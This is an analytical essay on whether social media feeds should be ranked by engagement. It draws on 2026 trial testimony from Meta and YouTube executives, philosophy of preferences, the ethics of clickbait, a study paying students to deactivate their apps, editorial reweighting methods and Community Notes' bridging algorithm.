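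People use a product more when they value it, but also when they feel compelled to use it, so a rise in use alone can't show which one caused it. Lanier told the jury that Kaley's use of Instagram had once reached 16 hours in a day. If time were a good proxy for value at that level, she would have been among Instagram's most satisfied users. The companies replied that her troubles came mostly from earlier circumstances, including a difficult home, and that she now uses social media very little.

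Zuckerberg also said that Meta no longer gives teams goals for time spent. Lee (2026), in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, reports that he dated the change to some point in 2017, in a deposition shown to jurors in a separate New Mexico case. Lanier showed the Los Angeles jury internal "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. The milestones may have been forecasts rather than targets, so both accounts could be true. But other testimony suggests that Meta still considered time spent when making decisions. George Volichenko, who worked on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, told a court in Oakland that his team had wanted to turn on break reminders for younger teenagers by default. He said the company refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", meaning its measures of how long and how often people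 use its products. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*, notes that Meta did turn the reminders on by default when it introduced teen accounts in 2024.

Goodrow defended YouTube in similar terms. "YouTube is not designed to maximize time," he told the Los Angeles jury, but "to give people the most value". Lanier confronted him with the company's old goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016, and pointed out that his pay rose with the share price. Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026) also reports that he argued YouTube regards endless scrolling as a failure, because it means the system hasn't found people what they want to watch. This is a better defence of YouTube than of feeds in general, because defenders of Twitter's ranked feed count its users' extra scrolling as a success.

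Goodrow applied the argument to his own children, testifying that they watch for five to six hours a day and that this is "very good" for them, according to the ABA Journal's *On witness stand, YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6*. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, conceded that some people spend more time on Instagram than they feel good about. He said that he and his colleagues call this "problematic use", "and that definitely happens", as Newsday reports. He added that profiting at the expense of people's well-being is bad for the company in the long run. This repeats the retention argument, but accepts that the time people spend may not reflect the value they get in the short run.

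All three men had a lot to lose. The jurors who found Meta and Google liable in March did not find Zuckerberg credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. That is a reason to discount his account of Meta's motives, but it has less bearing on his assumption about value and use, which economists with nothing at stake also make.

### Whose taste counts

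Some defenders of engagement ranking think its critics mostly dislike what other people enjoy. The quarrel is older than social media. In 1961 Newton Minow, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission, told broadcasters that television was a "vast wasteland". Two decades later Mark Fowler, who then held the same job, argued that what interests the public defines the public interest. On this view, someone who calls a programme trash is usually judging what other people watch, and a platform that demotes the programme puts the critic's taste in place of the viewer's.

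Some clickbait supports this argument. For example, the Upworthy video with the headline about two lesbians who had a baby was a young man's speech defending his family. A rule against headlines that withhold information might well have kept it from reaching a wide audience.

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, made the best-known version of the case for social media in *You and the Algorithm* (2021). He objected that critics portray people as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". City A.M.'s *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed* quotes the passage in which he asked readers to look in the mirror and give up the "false comfort" of believing that machines had manipulated them all along. In his main analogy (republished with the essay by SmartCompany), the fridge is empty and you are asked to pick up some food on the way home. You do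 the shopping, your partner cooks, and the dinner is the work of both of you.

The analogy suited a feed made mostly of posts from friends and pages the user had chosen. It suits a feed full of strangers' posts less well, because there the partner also does the shopping, based on what you ate last week. A reply in Tech Policy Press called Clegg's empowered user a myth and objected to his picture of people as rational choosers. Clegg himself didn't think the existing arrangement was good enough, and wrote that people needed to see more of how these systems work and have more control over them. Facebook made it easier to switch to a chronological feed as his essay came out, though few people use such controls.

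YouTube offers some evidence that popular taste is better than critics fear. Goodrow writes that far more videos are uploaded claiming the Earth is flat than claiming it is round, but the flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average. He gives no figures, and YouTube had been demoting such videos since 2019, which would have cut their audience whatever viewers wanted. Zuckerberg described the opposite pattern on Facebook in 2018. In a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, he wrote that people engage more with content as it gets close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

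The charge of elitism works well against a critic who wants other people to watch better things, but much less well against users who complain about their own habits. Goodrow, for example, admits to having stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Engagement ranking also builds other people's judgment into the feed, as when someone at Facebook decided that a long comment was worth 30 likes.

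### When the headline misleads

Unlike Samuelson's shopper, who knows what is in the basket, a reader who clicks on a misleading headline doesn't know what they are choosing, so the click reveals only what they expected to find. Goodrow's defence of clicks shows this problem. He writes, "After all, you wouldn't click on something you don't want to watch," and then describes a tennis fan who clicks on one supposed Wimbledon highlight after another before finding any footage of the match.

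Defenders reply that later behaviour corrects the mistake. Watch time shows which videos people abandon within seconds. If a video holds people's attention but leaves them feeling cheated, they should eventually come back less often, which will lower retention.

The reply is a good one for cases of outright deception. Each later measure reflects a better-informed choice, since people know more after watching a video than before, and more still after a month on the site. But later measures also give a platform less information about any particular item. A user who returns tomorrow has accepted a whole feed, and five bad posts out of 35 may not be enough to put them off. To measure the effect of those five, a platform has to remove them for a random group and wait, and Facebook's test without clickbait penalties suggests that a month is too short. Retention can correct for clickbait only if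 the platform runs this slow experiment and acts on the result, and until then the platform still ranks the feed by faster signals.

### When friends stay

The argument from return visits also depends on people being free to leave a feed they dislike. On a social network, leaving the feed can mean leaving friends, event invitations and group chats. Suppose a user values contact with friends at 10 and the feed at −4, because she regrets most of what she reads there. She stays because she is still 6 better off than if she left, and she would stay even if she valued the feed at −9. Keeping her account is therefore almost no evidence of whether she likes the ranking, and it can't show whether she would prefer that everybody left together.

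This refutes the simple claim that people would quit if they weren't happy, but it is a much weaker objection to the evidence from the holdouts. Twitter users would have lost the same friends by leaving whichever feed they had, so the prospect of losing friends can't explain why those with the chronological feed saw 38% fewer posts. Lanier's question still applies, because a feed that is better at forming habits would produce the same gap as a feed that people value more.

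People can also cut back without leaving. The user in the example could answer her messages and close the app. If she scrolls for half an hour instead, her friends aren't what keeps her scrolling. Time in the feed is better evidence of what people want than daily active users, a count that includes people who open the app only to reply to a friend.

The objection is serious for Facebook and Instagram, where many people keep an account because everyone they know has one. It is weaker for YouTube if, as Goodrow told the jury, the site isn't a forum for friends to connect. A return visit is then better evidence that people want what YouTube shows them, though someone tired of the recommendations may still come back for a creator who publishes nowhere else.

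## The case for considered preferences and against clickbait

If Cristos Goodrow wishes he had spent his late nights learning a language instead of watching random videos, he himself is complaining about his feed.

A considered preference is one that a person would endorse after reflection. People who think feeds should serve considered preferences claim only that when a user's habits conflict with the user's own judgement of those habits, the feed should follow the judgement. They don't have to claim that documentaries are better than crime shows.

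### Wanting to want something else

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew the distinction behind this view in 1971. Course notes from Pomona College set out his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire without the volition is a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving for a drug so that he can understand them, but doesn't want the craving to make him take it.

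Frankfurt also compared several kinds of addict, and a similar comparison applies to feeds. Suppose three people each watch two hours of celebrity gossip a night. The first wishes that gossip didn't draw her in. The second is delighted with her habit. The third, whom Frankfurt would have called a wanton, has never cared which of her desires wins. Their viewing histories could be identical, so a system that learned only from those histories would give all three the same feed. A feed based on considered preferences would show less gossip to the first viewer and just as much to the second, but the third has no considered preference about her habit for it to follow. If many people are like her, a platform can't uncover their considered preferences by collecting better data, because someone would first have to get them to think about their habits.

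The Pomona notes also ask why second-order desires should take priority. A boy whose parents taught him that novels are a waste of time may wish he didn't enjoy them, yet he may be better off if he keeps reading. He might later wish he felt less guilty about it, which raises the question of why anyone should stop at the second order. According to the philosopher Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles put more weight on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with one desire rather than another. This stops the regress, because the desire that counts is the one the person identifies with, whatever its order. But this version of the theory is less helpful for the many people who are half-hearted about how they spend their evenings.

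### What a choice leaves out

The economist Amartya Sen arrived at a similar idea by attacking revealed preference. Economists give each person a single ranking of the options, then use it to predict what they will choose, measure how well off they are, and summarise what they think ought to happen. In a 1977 passage reprinted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen asked whether one ranking could serve all three purposes. He wrote that a person might choose with perfect consistency, but if they have no use for the distinctions between these concepts, they "must be a bit of a fool".

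Sen proposed that people can also rank their rankings. Suppose a viewer ranks crime shows above documentaries, and chooses accordingly most evenings, but can imagine having the opposite ranking. If she ranks the opposite ranking above her current one, she would rather be a person who prefers documentaries. Sen's main interest was moral commitment. According to *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), he thought an earlier theory gave each person two orderings but no basis, such as a ranking of rankings, for choosing between them when they conflicted.

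Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies ideas from Frankfurt and Sen to feeds. He imagines skipping one video, x, and then watching another, y, for twelve seconds. He may enjoy videos like y and want more, or y may have caught his eye though he doesn't care which kind he sees. He might think y a waste of time and prefer x, or think both a waste and prefer some other kind. He might have hated every second, or not have been watching because his spouse had started talking to him. In each case, the feed is likely to show him more videos like y.

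More data would correct some of these errors. Spouses don't time their interruptions to favour one kind of video, so the interruptions should roughly cancel out over hundreds of views. But if flashy videos catch his eye every time and he regrets them every time, more views won't correct the error. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that the error has a consistent direction. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than deliberate choices and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system trained to predict behaviour therefore becomes best at predicting those reactions. The mechanism is plausible, but Lerman proposes a framework and does not measure the size of the effect.

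Brown goes too far in concluding that behaviour can't reveal second-order preferences at all. Someone who keeps pressing "not interested" on gossip, or deletes an app every January, gives some indication of what he thinks of his habit. But such actions are much rarer than views, so a feed that learns mostly from views will mostly miss them. Samuelson's shopper at least decided to buy the basket of goods, and Brown is more persuasive when he doubts that twelve seconds of watching is a decision at all.

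### One story under three headlines

Not every enticing headline wrongs the reader. In an invented local story, engineers on a routine inspection find an eleven-metre crack in the deck of Mill Bridge. Nobody is hurt and the bridge isn't about to fall, but the council closes it for two weeks of repairs. An editor could choose a false headline, a true one that withholds the point, or a true and vivid one. Critics complain that clickbait deceives people, manipulates them by bypassing their judgement, and wastes attention they would not have given, and each headline can be tested against these complaints.

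| Headline | Deception | Manipulation | Wasted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mill Bridge Collapses" | Yes | Only through the lie | Yes, for most who click |
| "Engineers Looked Under Mill Bridge. Here's What They Found" | Only if readers expect something much bigger | To a small degree | Yes, for people who don't use the bridge |
| "Crack as Long as a Bus Shuts Mill Bridge for Two Weeks" | No | No | Rarely |

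**Deception.** The collapse headline gives people a false belief even if they never click. They may phone a relative who drives that way, and may never see a correction. People who scroll past the "Here's What They Found" teaser learn nothing, true or false, though it could still mislead them by suggestion if they reasonably expected a bomb or a body. Accurate details can also mislead. If the crack were a harmless hairline and the council had closed the bridge to repaint it, a headline about a crack as long as a bus would give readers the wrong idea even though every word was true.

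Deception is the most serious of the three charges against clickbait and the easiest to check, because anyone can compare a headline with its article. But the charge doesn't apply to most of the clickbait that annoys people, because what those headlines do say is accurate.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whom Brown cites, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. According to a leaked Facebook strategy document they discuss, the company could tell from young people's activity when they felt "stressed", "defeated" or like a "failure". An advertiser who reached them at that moment could profit from an insecurity they didn't know they had revealed.

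The curiosity gap that teasers rely on is common knowledge, and the University of Florida's extension service, UF/IFAS, even describes it in public guidance. Readers can see what the editor is doing and click anyway, but they can't see why the teaser reached them. If the ranking shows it mainly to people whose histories suggest that they can't resist teasers, the hidden influence lies in the selection of readers rather than in the headline.

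*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) quotes a broader idea from the philosophers Hausman and Welch, which covers open as well as hidden influence. Hausman and Welch contrast rational persuasion with "shaping", which means using flaws in people's decision-making to get them to choose one option over another. If any influence other than a good reason counted as shaping, even the bus headline would be suspect, because a bus catches the eye more than "eleven metres" does, although the length is the same. A large photograph would be suspect for the same reason. A definition that covered all of these wouldn't help tell clickbait from good writing.

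A narrower test is whether a device helps readers grasp a fact that bears on their decision or keeps that fact from them. The bus makes the size of the crack easier to picture. The teaser leaves out the closure, the one fact readers need to decide whether the story matters to them. So the teaser interferes with their judgement, though the stakes are low and they can recover in seconds.

**Wasted attention.** Suppose 10,000 people see the teaser and 600 click, of whom 100 use the bridge. The other 500 each spend twenty seconds finding out that the story doesn't concern them, nearly three hours in total. With the bus headline, most of them would have scrolled past. Many of the drivers wouldn't have clicked either, because they would already have known from the headline to take another route. The bus headline may therefore get fewer clicks because it is more useful.

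Clickbait doesn't always waste the attention it attracts. Some people presumably watched Zach Wahls's speech only because of Upworthy's headline and were glad they had. It is fairer to count a click as wasted only if the reader wouldn't have clicked knowing what was on the page and doesn't endorse the click afterwards.

This makes the amount of waste depend on the reader. Brown quotes an example from Schuster and Lazar, the headline "she was famous in the 90s, see what she looks like now". Even if the article delivers exactly that, a reader who would prefer not to be the kind of person who clicks on such things loses by clicking, while one who enjoys them without regret loses nothing. A clickbait classifier that gives each headline a single score for all readers can't account for this difference. It is better suited to catching lies and missing information, which are faults whoever is reading.

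### The creators' defence

Many people who make good things use enticing titles and see no need to apologise for it. Derek Muller, who makes science videos for the YouTube channel Veritasium, defends the practice in *We Need To Talk About Clickbait* (2021). According to an automated summary, Glasp's *Why Is Clickbait So Effective on YouTube?* (2021), he distinguishes clickbait that attracts attention while representing the video accurately from clickbait that misleads viewers or withholds information to make them curious. Muller favours the accurate type, which he calls "legitbait", according to Briefy's *Clickbait is Unreasonably Effective*. He argues that it lets him teach complex science to people who might otherwise never have come across it.

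He seems to have taken his own advice, since the video is now called "Clickbait is Unreasonably Effective" (TheTVDB, *Clickbait is Unreasonably Effective*, 2021). The new title states a conclusion, whereas the original gave only the subject. Whether or not the change increased his views, it shows that a title can become more enticing and more informative at once.

The strongest part of the defence is that a video needs an audience. A careful explanation of black holes teaches nobody if nobody opens it. On a platform that uses clicks to decide who sees a video next, one with a dull title can stop reaching new viewers within hours, so choosing such a title is no virtue. Under Muller's own classification, the bus headline is acceptable and the other two are not, so he isn't defending the practices that critics most dislike.

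Competition is a reasonable excuse too, up to a point. In the game with tricks and quality, a creator who gives up tricks loses their place to a rival who doesn't, and the feed hardly improves because another enticing title replaces theirs. So it would be harsh to blame a small science channel for writing teasers. The editor who invented a bridge collapse could offer the same excuse, but competition excuses at most taking a few seconds of readers' time, not lying to them.

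If creators write teasers only because everyone else does, they should welcome a ranking that demotes everyone's teasers, because none of them would then fall behind by stopping. A creator who opposes such a ranking must have some other reason for using teasers.

The defence of clickbait is weakest where it claims that an enticing title harms no one if it keeps its promise. The Mill Bridge article does tell readers what the engineers found, as its teaser promises, but the 500 people who don't use the bridge have still lost their twenty seconds. Feeds also have a limited number of places, so a video that gets one because of its title pushes another down. Viewers lose nothing if the two videos are equally good, but if the displaced one was better and only had a worse title, they lose the difference and will never know about it.

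Briefy also reports Muller's examples of videos that got many more views after he made their titles and thumbnails more accurate and informative. This is encouraging because it suggests that honesty needn't reduce clicks. But view counts don't show whether the extra viewers learned anything or were glad they watched, and the defence depends on those benefits.

### Is there a true preference to find?

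The argument so far assumes that users have considered preferences that a platform could, in principle, find out. The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt this. They criticise a method they call preference purification, in which behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control.

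Some inconsistencies are hard to sort into mistakes and true preferences. In one experiment Infante and colleagues discuss, students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students were given the mug first and then asked at what prices they would sell it back, and their median was $7.12. Being given a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers chose free snacks to be delivered a week later. Whatever the time of delivery, they picked more unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The time of choosing shouldn't matter, but the results don't show that choosing an apple is more rational than choosing a Mars bar.

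Infante and colleagues argue that to purify such choices, economists have to picture a person as an inner rational agent who always knows what it prefers but is trapped in a faulty psychological shell that gets in its way. They test this picture with a cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who shares all of Joe's feelings but has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact in his memory. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do for his pleasure and what the fruit would do for his health, but no known formula combines those two quantities into one, so his reasoning may leave the choice open. He still feels Joe's pull towards the more prominent item, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning if he gives in to it. So even a perfect reasoner's choice could depend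 on the display, and in that case Joe has no hidden preference for anyone to recover.

A feed contains thousands of items, and their position affects what people choose, as it does with dishes on a counter. The argument also challenges Lerman's contrast between quick reactions and reflective judgement. Infante and colleagues point out that slow, deliberate thinking probably evolved to support faster processes, so we cannot assume that it can produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

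Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questioned this critique. His Joe cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, which seems to be enough evidence that he prefers fruit, without assuming an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he would have regretted the fruit if he had found in the cafeteria that he had too little money for cake. Asking him which of these moments shows his true self doesn't help, since his answer may also depend on context.

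A user's answer to a survey about her feed can depend on when she is asked. She may say a run of silly videos was worth her time when she has just laughed at them, and say the opposite on Sunday morning. If the platform treats the Sunday answer as her real preference, it is choosing between two judgments that she hasn't reconciled herself.

This is a strong objection to any platform that claims to know what its users really want, but a weaker one to the case against clickbait. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. People who click to read about a collapsed bridge and find one closed for repairs have made the same kind of mistake, and we can recognise it without a theory of their inner selves. A reader who clicks on the teaser, but would have scrolled past if the headline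 had mentioned the closure, has made a mistake that is nearly as clear. The objection applies more strongly to the decision to show Goodrow fewer random videos and more language lessons, because he knew what both were like, as Joe knows about cake and fruit.

### Asking people and keeping to what they decided

Designers of a feed can take account of what people think of their habits without assuming that people have a true self, most simply by asking them. Brown, drawing on the psychologist Paul Slovic, accepts that people construct some preferences only when a question prompts them. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents may not realise that she would rather paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Even if she formed this preference only when asked, her answer deserves weight because she gave it after thinking and is prepared to live by it.

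But if a question can help create a preference, whoever writes the question or decides when to ask it has some power over the answer. Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest approach for professionals who must act on inconsistent evidence, such as a doctor with an unconscious patient's conflicting survey answers. The doctor can adjust the answers to fit a workable model, provided she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. A platform is in a similar position because it has to rank posts somehow. It can combine the clicks users make at midnight with the answers they give on Sunday in one score, provided it admits that it chose the weights.

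The commitments people make are also evidence of their considered preferences. Brown describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their own screen time that they couldn't easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. People who join a study of screen time may be keener than most to cut it. Still, these participants kept their limits after repeatedly running into them, which is better evidence of what they want than a single remark.

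A platform that enforces a user's scrolling limit at midnight favours her earlier decision over her present wish to keep scrolling. It can do so because she set the limit for exactly this situation and can still undo it. If cancelling takes a day's notice, she can remove the limit after a lasting change of mind but not on tonight's impulse. This doesn't require treating either preference as her true one, since she has only chosen how to settle conflicts between them. The same approach would work for clickbait if a user could tell the feed once to hide headlines that withhold the point, instead of having to resist each one.

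Infante and colleagues should mostly accept this, because they would rather respect people's choices than purify them, and setting a limit is a choice. The same principle would require a platform not to impose a limit on anyone who had thought about it and didn't want one.

People can also miss things about themselves when they reflect on what they want. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. She would probably never have asked for either, so she would have learned less about herself from a feed that followed only her requests. Brown proposes that the platform tell users what patterns it has found in their viewing and ask whether they want more of the same. That would give them something to reflect on, but a question about someone's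 sexuality could do real harm if it appeared on the family television.

WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a project in which academics and Meta employees changed Facebook's ranking for volunteers so that it responded to their feedback over several months.

Considered preferences are easiest to learn from volunteers, who have agreed to answer. Brown notes that many users see no value in the controls that platforms offer. When people never reply, a platform has no commitments of theirs to honour and can only guess at their considered preferences from what others have said. It can still safely assume that they don't want to read false reports of a bridge collapse, but it has much less evidence about whether they would like fewer crime shows.

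## The case for counting people other than the user

Suppose a man spends his evenings watching videos that mock a particular schoolteacher. He has thought about the habit and is happy with it, so a feed that followed his considered preferences would show him more. The teacher has never opened the app, but strangers now laugh at her in the supermarket. The man's clicks and survey answers measure how much he values the videos, but not how much they harm her.

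Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction an externality, and factory smoke is the usual example. People who want externalities considered when feeds are ranked agree that the user's satisfaction matters, but they deny that it should be the only consideration.

### Who else has a claim

The people a popular post insults or lies about have the clearest claim to be counted, and in politics there are many of them. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about political opponents get substantially more shares. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that they get about twice as many as posts about the author's own side. Ranking also contributes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based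 ranking amplified hostile posts about the other side, compared with a chronological feed. X's formula subtracts points if the viewer is likely to report a post, but it has no term for how the post's target would feel about it.

People who read something false may enjoy it and never find out it was false, but others can be harmed if those readers pass it on, or vote or refuse a vaccine because of it. Asking users whether they were satisfied won't reliably detect this harm. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes an experiment in which some algorithms were more likely to leave participants with polarized and inaccurate beliefs, and participants' opinions of the content didn't always match its quality.

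Facebook has tried asking whether a post is good or bad for the world. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2020 internal analysis found that posts with very high reach got more "bad for the world" answers and fewer "good" ones than average.

People whose posts are crowded out by popular ones have a weaker claim. IPPR, a British think tank, complains in *Revealed* that social media shows twice as much content from strangers as from friends and family. But any ranking leaves out nearly everything, and nobody is entitled to one of thirty-five places. A publisher has a real complaint when its careful report loses a place to a worse one with a more misleading headline. So does the public, which then hears less about things like bridge closures.

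Not everyone hurt by a post has a claim against it. A minister whose fraud a newspaper exposes may suffer more than the schoolteacher does without being wronged. Anyone who wants a feed to account for other people's interests therefore has to decide which harms are wrongs, and they can't determine that from click data.

### What people think should spread

Steve Rathje and colleagues asked 511 Americans, a sample representative by age, gender and ethnicity, what goes viral on social media and what should. In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, they report that participants expected divisive posts, moral outrage, negativity and misinformation to spread but thought they shouldn't. Participants wanted accurate, nuanced and educational content to spread but doubted that it did. Their answers depended little on their politics or how much they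 used social media.

This fits the "paradox of virality" that Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) describe in *The Psychology of Virality*: widely shared content is often not widely liked.

Someone who clicks on outrage can sincerely want less of it in circulation, just as a driver can sincerely support a speed limit that he sometimes breaks. A defender of engagement ranking will object that people give up nothing by giving these answers, as with the viewer's wish for more documentaries. I think that objection is weaker here, because the question was about what should reach everybody.

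The survey's wording is a bigger problem. Hardly anyone will say that misinformation should go viral, so agreement on that is easy to get. People disagree about which posts are misinformation, and the survey didn't ask them to classify any. *A cross-country examination of normative expectations of social media platforms* (Stroud, Wilner and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed over 20,000 people in 20 countries, also found that expectations differ between countries.

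### Paying for everyone to leave

The earlier argument about friends did not settle whether users who stay because their friends do would prefer that everybody left together. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students this question, with money at stake.

The researchers asked student users of TikTok and Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Then they described a mass deactivation at each student's university and asked again. Finally, they asked whether the student would rather have all participants' accounts deactivated, including their own, or keep things as they were. Each student chose between a series of offers until the researchers had narrowed the value to a $20 range. A computer would draw the actual offer, so students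 couldn't gain by exaggerating.

| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they need if other students have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for this | 60% | 46% |
| What non-users would pay for everyone to leave | $65 | $39 |

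The average TikTok user is $55 better off than if they were left out while their friends used it, but $24 worse off than if nobody at the university used it. A researcher who asked only the first question would find only the $55 benefit. The $79 difference is roughly the cost of being left out. It is close to the $65 that non-users, who are already left out, would pay for nobody at the university to use TikTok.

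Bursztyn and colleagues call this a trap. Each student does better by staying, whatever the others do, but each one who stays makes leaving worse for the others. This can happen without anyone being addicted or mistaken. The most common reason users gave the researchers for staying was fear of missing out.

The result is firmer for TikTok than for Instagram. The median TikTok user would pay $10 for everyone to leave the app, but the median Instagram user would need to receive $10, so Instagram's negative average comes from a minority with strong feelings. The study also sampled only 25 people who didn't use Instagram. But when users were asked the simpler question of whether they would prefer a world without the app, more Instagram users (57%) than TikTok users (33%) said yes.

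About half of the users the researchers approached declined, and those who declined probably liked the apps more. The mass deactivation never happened, because it required recruiting two-thirds of a university's students. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of reaching that target at 45% on average, which seems too high. But when the researchers ran the same procedure on map apps, the value stayed large and positive, so the method doesn't produce negative values by itself.

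The study values whole platforms and does not directly examine ranking. Even a feed without clickbait could make people afraid of missing out. The study matters to the argument about ranking because it shows that people's use of a platform does not prove that it benefits them. Zuckerberg's assumption that people do more of what is valuable can hold for each user individually even when most users would pay to be rid of the platform.

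### An editor's mix

One way to act on the interests of others is to rank content by an editorial standard, a mix that somebody has decided readers ought to get. Newspapers have long done this with their front pages. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, NAILS, that applies such a standard without giving every reader the same page.

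NAILS starts with a recommender that already predicts how likely each reader is to choose each article. It adds up the predictions over all readers to find the share that each category gets now. Then it multiplies the probability for every article by

target share of its category / current share of its category

and rescales each reader's probabilities so that they add up to 1. In this invented example, the editors want less entertainment and more news and opinion.

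| Article | Current share → target | Multiplier | Gossip reader | Football fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film star's divorce | 40% → 20% | 0.5 | 0.50 → 0.25 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Cup final report | 30% → 30% | 1 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| Council investigation | 20% → 30% | 1.5 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.10 → 0.15 |
| Column on housing | 10% → 20% | 2 | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.05 → 0.10 |

With the correction, the gossip reader gets the council investigation first and the divorce second, and the football fan still gets the cup final. If there were two articles about film stars, the correction would halve both their scores, so each reader's favourite of the two would still rank higher. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much of the correction to apply.

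Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on records from more than a million readers of Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid. Their target was the mix of articles that editors had put forward. NAILS moved the recommendations towards that mix, but not very far in individual readers' lists, where a standard measure of mismatch fell from 3.80 to 3.42 at best. An older method that builds each list to fit the target reduced it to 0.50. The comparison is a little unfair because NAILS is designed to produce the right mix across all readers, so a football fan may still get mostly football.

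The ranking also became slightly better at predicting readers' past clicks when it used the editors' target, but it generally became worse when the target was equal shares for every category. So an editorial standard doesn't have to reduce engagement, though it may if it doesn't reflect what readers came for. These results come from past clicks, and nobody yet knows how readers would react to the new mix over several months.

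Categories are a crude standard, since a council investigation can have a misleading headline too. But the formula works with any label, including a clickbait score. It could also help implement IPPR's proposal to legally require platforms to promote material from charities, community groups and public bodies.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. The best-documented case is Community Notes on X, which ranks short corrections to posts, not the posts themselves. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's, and X shows a note publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful.

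X counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and models each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the general mean, and i(rater) is higher for people who rate everything generously. The two f terms are viewpoint factors. They have the same sign when rater and note are on the same side, so their product raises the prediction, and it lowers the prediction when they are on opposite sides. The note term, i(note), is the approval left over after the model accounts for generosity and shared viewpoint.

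The system infers a rater's politics from past ratings, without being told them. Meta's *community notes* page gives an example for its own version, in which Alex and Harshita rate five notes on football videos as helpful and Maria rates all five as unhelpful, so Maria probably sees football differently. If all three later approve of the same note, Maria's agreement with the other two is the informative part.

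*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the current thresholds. X publishes a note if its note term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. Suppose ten equally generous people rate two notes. Eight raters have a viewpoint factor of +1 and two have −1, and the general mean is 0.2.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight raters at +1 | All 1 | Four 1, four 0.5 |
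| Two raters at −1 | Both 0 | One 1, one 0.5 |
| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note's viewpoint factor | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Note term** | **0.30** | **0.55** |

Note A has the higher average rating and would win under majority rule, but viewpoint explains most of its support. The model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one, which matches the ratings exactly and leaves only 0.30 for the note itself. Both camps rate Note B alike, so all of its approval above the mean goes into the note term.

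The table leaves out the penalty X applies to large values when it fits the model, which is five times as heavy on the note term as on the viewpoint factors. Laprevotte calculates that this works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero to every note. With ten real ratings, Note B would score only 0.29. It would need 24 ratings of the same kind to reach 0.40, a score Note A would never reach, however many ratings like its own it collected.

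This caution makes the system slow. X publishes about 9% of notes, and they appear on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it.

A feed could rank posts in the same way, and field experiments have tested this. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms already measure how diverse a post's audience is, and that people from those platforms generally found that posts with more diverse audiences were of higher quality. In a 2020 Facebook study, comments that drew engagement from across the political spectrum were of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* also argues that ranking by what is popular on both sides would bring out moderate voices and reveal agreement that people don't know exists.

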